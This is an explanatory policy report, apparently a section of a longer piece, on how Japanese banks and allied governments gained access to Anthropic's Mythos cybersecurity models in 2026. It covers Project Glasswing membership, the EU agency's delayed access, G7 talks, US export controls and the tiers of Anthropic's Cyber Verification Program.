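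Banks used the option widely in October. Early on October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites worldwide, announced that they would release a patch for two critical flaws that night. Attackers could use them to run programs on a website's server and steal customer data. Shortly before 10 p.m., Prime Minister Takaichi asked people in a post on X to deal with the matter that night.

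Many companies took their websites offline until they had installed the patch, in case attackers used it to find the flaws and exploit them first. Of Japan's 95 regional banks, 85 suspended some services (髙岡, 2026, *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣*). MUFG Bank announced the next morning that customers temporarily could not open investment trust accounts or upload identity documents, among other things.

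The banks avoided the worst outcome, a paralysis of payments. The episode suggests that they can suspend minor online services at short notice without causing a panic. It was a much easier test than the suspension of cash machines that Masahiko Kato of the bankers' association had warned of in June, because a customer who can wait a day to open an investment account may not be able to wait a day to pay the rent. Reuters' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) listed online banking as another service at risk.

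### What Japanese banks have reported

No Japanese bank or ministry appears to have published how many flaws Mythos found, how many were serious or how many have been repaired. Katayama said in June that testing had started, but neither she nor the working group seems to have released any results since.

Some of this secrecy is deliberate. The FSA said at the outset that it would not disclose details of the working group's meetings, because they involved cybersecurity information. The Next Web reported in May that Glasswing's terms also restrict what partners may disclose about the model's output. Banks also have reason not to describe flaws they haven't yet repaired, since doing so would help thieves.

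The best glimpse of the work is 北山's September description of a large, unnamed bank. Over the summer, the bank expanded its cybersecurity team from about 300 people to 500 by transferring about 50 employees and bringing in many more people from vendors and consultancies. Staff still said they were short of people. There were more patches that summer than in an average past year.

If the patch figure is for the same bank, as the report implies, and the summer lasted three months, the bank was patching at more than four times its usual rate with two-thirds more people. The report does not show how many patches were still waiting, or how many of the flaws Mythos found by searching the bank's own code. The bank may have spent most of the summer installing other companies' patches, which it would have had to do even without Mythos.

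A Japanese bank could publish totals, as Mozilla and Cloudflare did, without disclosing individual flaws. It could also report how many days it usually takes to repair a serious one.

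## Which other allies got access and how Washington decided

Japan got Mythos Preview after its finance minister asked the US Treasury Secretary for it. Organisations in more than a dozen other countries appear to have joined Project Glasswing on the same day, and most of their governments have not explained how. Japanese banks could plan around a published US rule for admitting allies, but if each country has to negotiate its own access, that access may depend on how well two ministers get on, which would strengthen the case made by critics of foreign dependence.

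The public evidence is good for Britain, Japan and the European Union, and thin for everyone else.

| Country or body | When | Who got access | Channel | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Before the April launch | AI Security Institute | Anthropic, for safety testing | The institute's published tests |
| Japan | June 2 | The government and some financial institutions | US Treasury and Anthropic | Two Japanese ministers |
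| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | June 2 | Not public | Project Glasswing | One unnamed source |
| France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden | June 2 | Euroclear and Swift in Belgium; otherwise not public | Project Glasswing | One unnamed source for the countries, none given for the companies |
| European Union | Offered in late May, testing by September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | European Commission and Anthropic | Commission spokesperson |
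| South Korea | June 2 | Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | Project Glasswing | A newspaper report that gives no source for the companies |
| India | June 2 | Not public | Project Glasswing | One unnamed source |
| NATO | June 2 | The alliance itself | Unknown | Unnamed sources |

June 2 is the date of Anthropic's announcement, and some organisations may have started much later.

### Was Japan the first foreign government?

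Britain was the first foreign government to get Mythos, because its AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview before the April launch. Japan can seem to have been first because Katayama announced the news so soon after Anthropic did. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that, as of June 1, Britain's was still the only foreign government known to have access.

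But the institute's job was to find out how dangerous the model was, and there are no reports that British ministries used it to look for flaws in their own software. Japan's government got it for that purpose, so the narrower claim that Japan was the first foreign government to get Mythos for its own defence may be true. This is hard to confirm because Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations at once and nobody has published when the US administration approved them.

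Bessent promised Japan access on May 12, the earliest known promise to an ally after Britain's. The EU was invited after a meeting in San Francisco on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

### Where the list of countries comes from

Anthropic said on June 2 that the new organisations were in more than 15 countries but did not name the countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* cited one "person familiar with the matter", who named Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

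That makes fourteen countries. The United States probably counts too, since the new members included Okta, an American maker of login software. Adding Britain would bring the total to the sixteen Anthropic gave, but no report names a new British member.

Other news outlets repeated the list without confirming it. Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, cited the Financial Times in reporting that India was included. Officials in India, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seem not to have commented publicly. The source was right about Japan, which is some reason to believe the rest of the list.

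A country could also be on the list without its government having the model. Two of the new members were based in Belgium: Euroclear, which settles trades in shares and bonds, and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. They are enough to explain Belgium's place on the list, and the Belgian government may not have received access.

The Financial Times named Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as new members without giving a source. Separate news accounts support the inclusion of SK Telecom, identifying it as the Korean company whose inclusion had alarmed American officials. The Financial Times is the only source for Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips, although one of its reporters was working on the story in Seoul.

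The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter for its claims about NATO and ENISA. ENISA and the European Commission later confirmed the claim about ENISA. In September, the technology site Techzine also described NATO as a member, but neither outlet quoted anyone from the alliance.

### The European Union's wait

Anthropic told the European Commission on the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said the two sides were still working out the conditions. Dubois and Murgia reported that open questions included how much Anthropic would see of the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model. The EU also had to set up a secure way to use the model.

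They had not finished when the export-control directive arrived on June 12. ENISA then learned that it could no longer have access, while some other Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. Techzine reported on June 19 that one of these was Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems.

If Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from ENISA, the European agency, as a precaution, it may have done the same to the Japanese institutions that month, which would explain why Katayama called "Mythos" suspended. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA had only been invited, while Japan already had access. Nobody has reported what happened to the foreign members who were using the model by then.

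The EU also applied pressure that Japan did not. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would "ensure" it got Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Those powers, which come from the EU's AI Act, took effect on August 2.

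In September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had limited the agency to defensive work and had not given it the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the threat of legal powers helped secure access. The timing is consistent with that, since access came about a month after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, when the Commission could not yet enforce anything, and the American order explains at least part of the delay.

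OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release. The agency was evidently able to handle such a model by then, so the slower talks with Anthropic probably had more to do with Anthropic's terms or Washington's closer watch on the company, though it is not clear which mattered more.

Seven EU countries were on the June list, and companies there may have been using Mythos while the EU's own agency was still waiting for access.

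### What the G7 agreed

The G7 was the obvious place to agree on a rule for allies. Its members are the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. Their finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on May 18 and 19. They discussed Mythos at a closed lunch on the first day, where the Americans gave what Katayama called a "very detailed explanation".

Besides access for like-minded countries, Katayama wanted the G7 to decide before the leaders' summit at Evian in June how members would respond jointly to an attack. The ministers agreed to less: their experts would monitor cyber risks closely, share ways of dealing with them and work out concrete measures before Evian, according to the Financial Services Agency. The next day they agreed to exchange more information and look for best practices, Katayama told reporters in remarks reproduced in Mondo Visione's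 *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

None of this would have given anyone access to the model. A French bank could learn from American experts how to patch faster, but it would still have to persuade Anthropic to let it use the model to search its own code.

A reporter pointed out to Katayama that access seemed to vary widely between countries. She replied that many participants expected their countries to move the same way as Japan, and she hoped that officials and cyber experts would turn this into something concrete over the following month. Participants had mentioned both the G7 and the Five Eyes as possible frameworks, so they had not settled which group of countries the arrangement should cover.

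The G7 summit at Evian did not automatically give members access. On June 30 Anthropic was still working out with the US government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners, including organisations in G7 countries.

### Why these countries and companies?

Anthropic's published test for the June expansion was how much harm a successful attack could do. This explains the choice of Swift and Samsung well, because a flaw in Swift's software could disrupt payments between banks worldwide, and a very large number of people carry Samsung phones. Neither company needed a finance minister to make that case. The test explains the choice of ENISA less well, since ENISA mainly advises and coordinates others.

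Trust in the recipient also mattered, as Katayama's reference to a threshold of trustworthiness suggested. South Korea is the best evidence that officials applied the threshold to organisations as well as countries. They objected to SK Telecom, but the same reports mention no objection to Samsung or SK Hynix. They had also approved organisations by name, which would have been unnecessary if alliance membership were enough.

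Nobody has published the threshold for access. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote in late June only that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". A bank in Osaka or Milan cannot tell from that phrase what it would have to do to qualify.

Intelligence ties explain less about who got access than Katayama's remark about the Five Eyes might suggest. Britain got the model early, but on the public record Canada, Australia and New Zealand got access on the same day as Japan, India and Switzerland, which are not members. An insider told Techzine that in September even Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have secretly shared the model with their closest partners, in which case intelligence ties mattered more than the public record suggests.

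Katayama's main argument was Japan's close financial ties to America, which also explain why two finance ministries handled the request. The June expansion included Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, but it also covered power and water, so such ties cannot have been a requirement.

The effect of diplomacy is harder to judge. Japan's talks won it a promise three weeks before the announcement and a say in when the news came out. But Japan got the model no sooner than India or Switzerland, neither of which is publicly known to have struck a bargain with Washington, though both may have negotiated in private. The Financial Times reported that banks, regulators and governments around the world had been lobbying for access or at least for briefings.

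Anthropic also needed little persuading. Dubois and Murgia recall that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April that he wanted "the governments of all our allies" to use its technology to defend democracies. All fourteen countries on the list are democracies, although India has no defence treaty with the United States and Switzerland is neutral.

Most likely, Anthropic chose organisations one at a time, mostly for the importance of their software, and the administration could object to any it distrusted. If so, Japan's agreement between ministers looks like an addition to this process rather than the usual route to access. That is better for Japan than a system based purely on favours, because a bank's access would not depend entirely on Katayama's friendship with Bessent. But there was still no rule that let outsiders tell in advance who would be approved.

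### After the controls ended

After the export controls ended on June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply foreigners, but it did not go back to choosing them on its own. According to Techzine, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first.

In August Anthropic was still adding Glasswing members "alongside US government partners", SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic was looking for organisations that protected critical infrastructure and had strict security controls. The same month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and other companies' defensive tools would soon include the model. A bank could then benefit from the model without an account for prompting it directly.

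Foreign users fell behind again on September 1. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and said, as it had in June, that it was coordinating with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. No export order required the restriction. So although ENISA's test of Mythos 5 was a success for the EU, American defenders had already started to replace that model.

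These months matter more to the argument about dependence than the eighteen days of controls do. The June order was a sudden emergency measure that Washington soon dropped, whereas the September delay was part of an ordinary product launch and gave American organisations earlier access than allied ones to a model that both wanted for defence. The delay may have been short, since Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applications five weeks later.

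### Applying from abroad in December 2026

Security teams have applied for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program since October 6, when *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the change. All three levels of the programme include the current version, Mythos 5.2, but the model's safeguards allow different kinds of security work at each level.

| Level | Meant for | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
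|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | Checking flaws, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and companies' own attack teams | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The most dangerous authorised tests | Up to 25 | None |

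The published conditions are much closer to a rule than anything available in the spring. An applicant for Defense Access has to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm a few precautions, such as replacing its access keys at least every seven days. The precautions become stricter from December 15. A Japanese regional bank that had no chance of joining Glasswing in June can at least read the requirements and apply.

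Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does not list eligible countries or require applicants to be American. It also accepts foreign proof, including a passport or national identity card for individuals and, for testing firms, accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme. Anthropic evidently expects applications from abroad, but it has not published how many foreign organisations it has approved or where they are.

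Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest of the three access levels, "in collaboration with the US government", and warns that this takes longer than other reviews. It does not explain what the government looks for or whether officials can veto an applicant. The rules mention no government involvement in reviews for the two lower levels.

Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access. That should include the Japanese institutions admitted in June, if they were still members. It is unclear whether the government reviewed them again for the move, and no Japanese official seems to have said which version of Mythos they now use. The limit of 25 people could also be awkward for a bank with 500 security staff, which would have to pick a small group for the most sensitive tests and apply for one of the lower levels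 for the rest.

Under the programme's current rules, Japanese IT vendors need permission of their own, a question Katayama left open in June. A bank's approval covers only work by its own people on its own systems, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. A vendor that wants to use Mythos on a client's software needs a second approval for that service, and the target for that decision is about a week. The vendor's staff then run the model and give the bank finished results.

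Japanese banks that worry about sending code abroad will like the data terms less. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, as it does with Fable. Some customers are exempt, and a planned system would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The terms do not specify whether any Japanese bank is exempt.

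Since November 30, verified security teams at American public agencies have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic does not seem to have announced an equivalent for allied governments. Their testing teams can apply to the ordinary programme, which has a category for government teams, but a Japanese ministry that wants to test a power grid or the link between two banks' payment systems may still have to wait for a review involving American officials.
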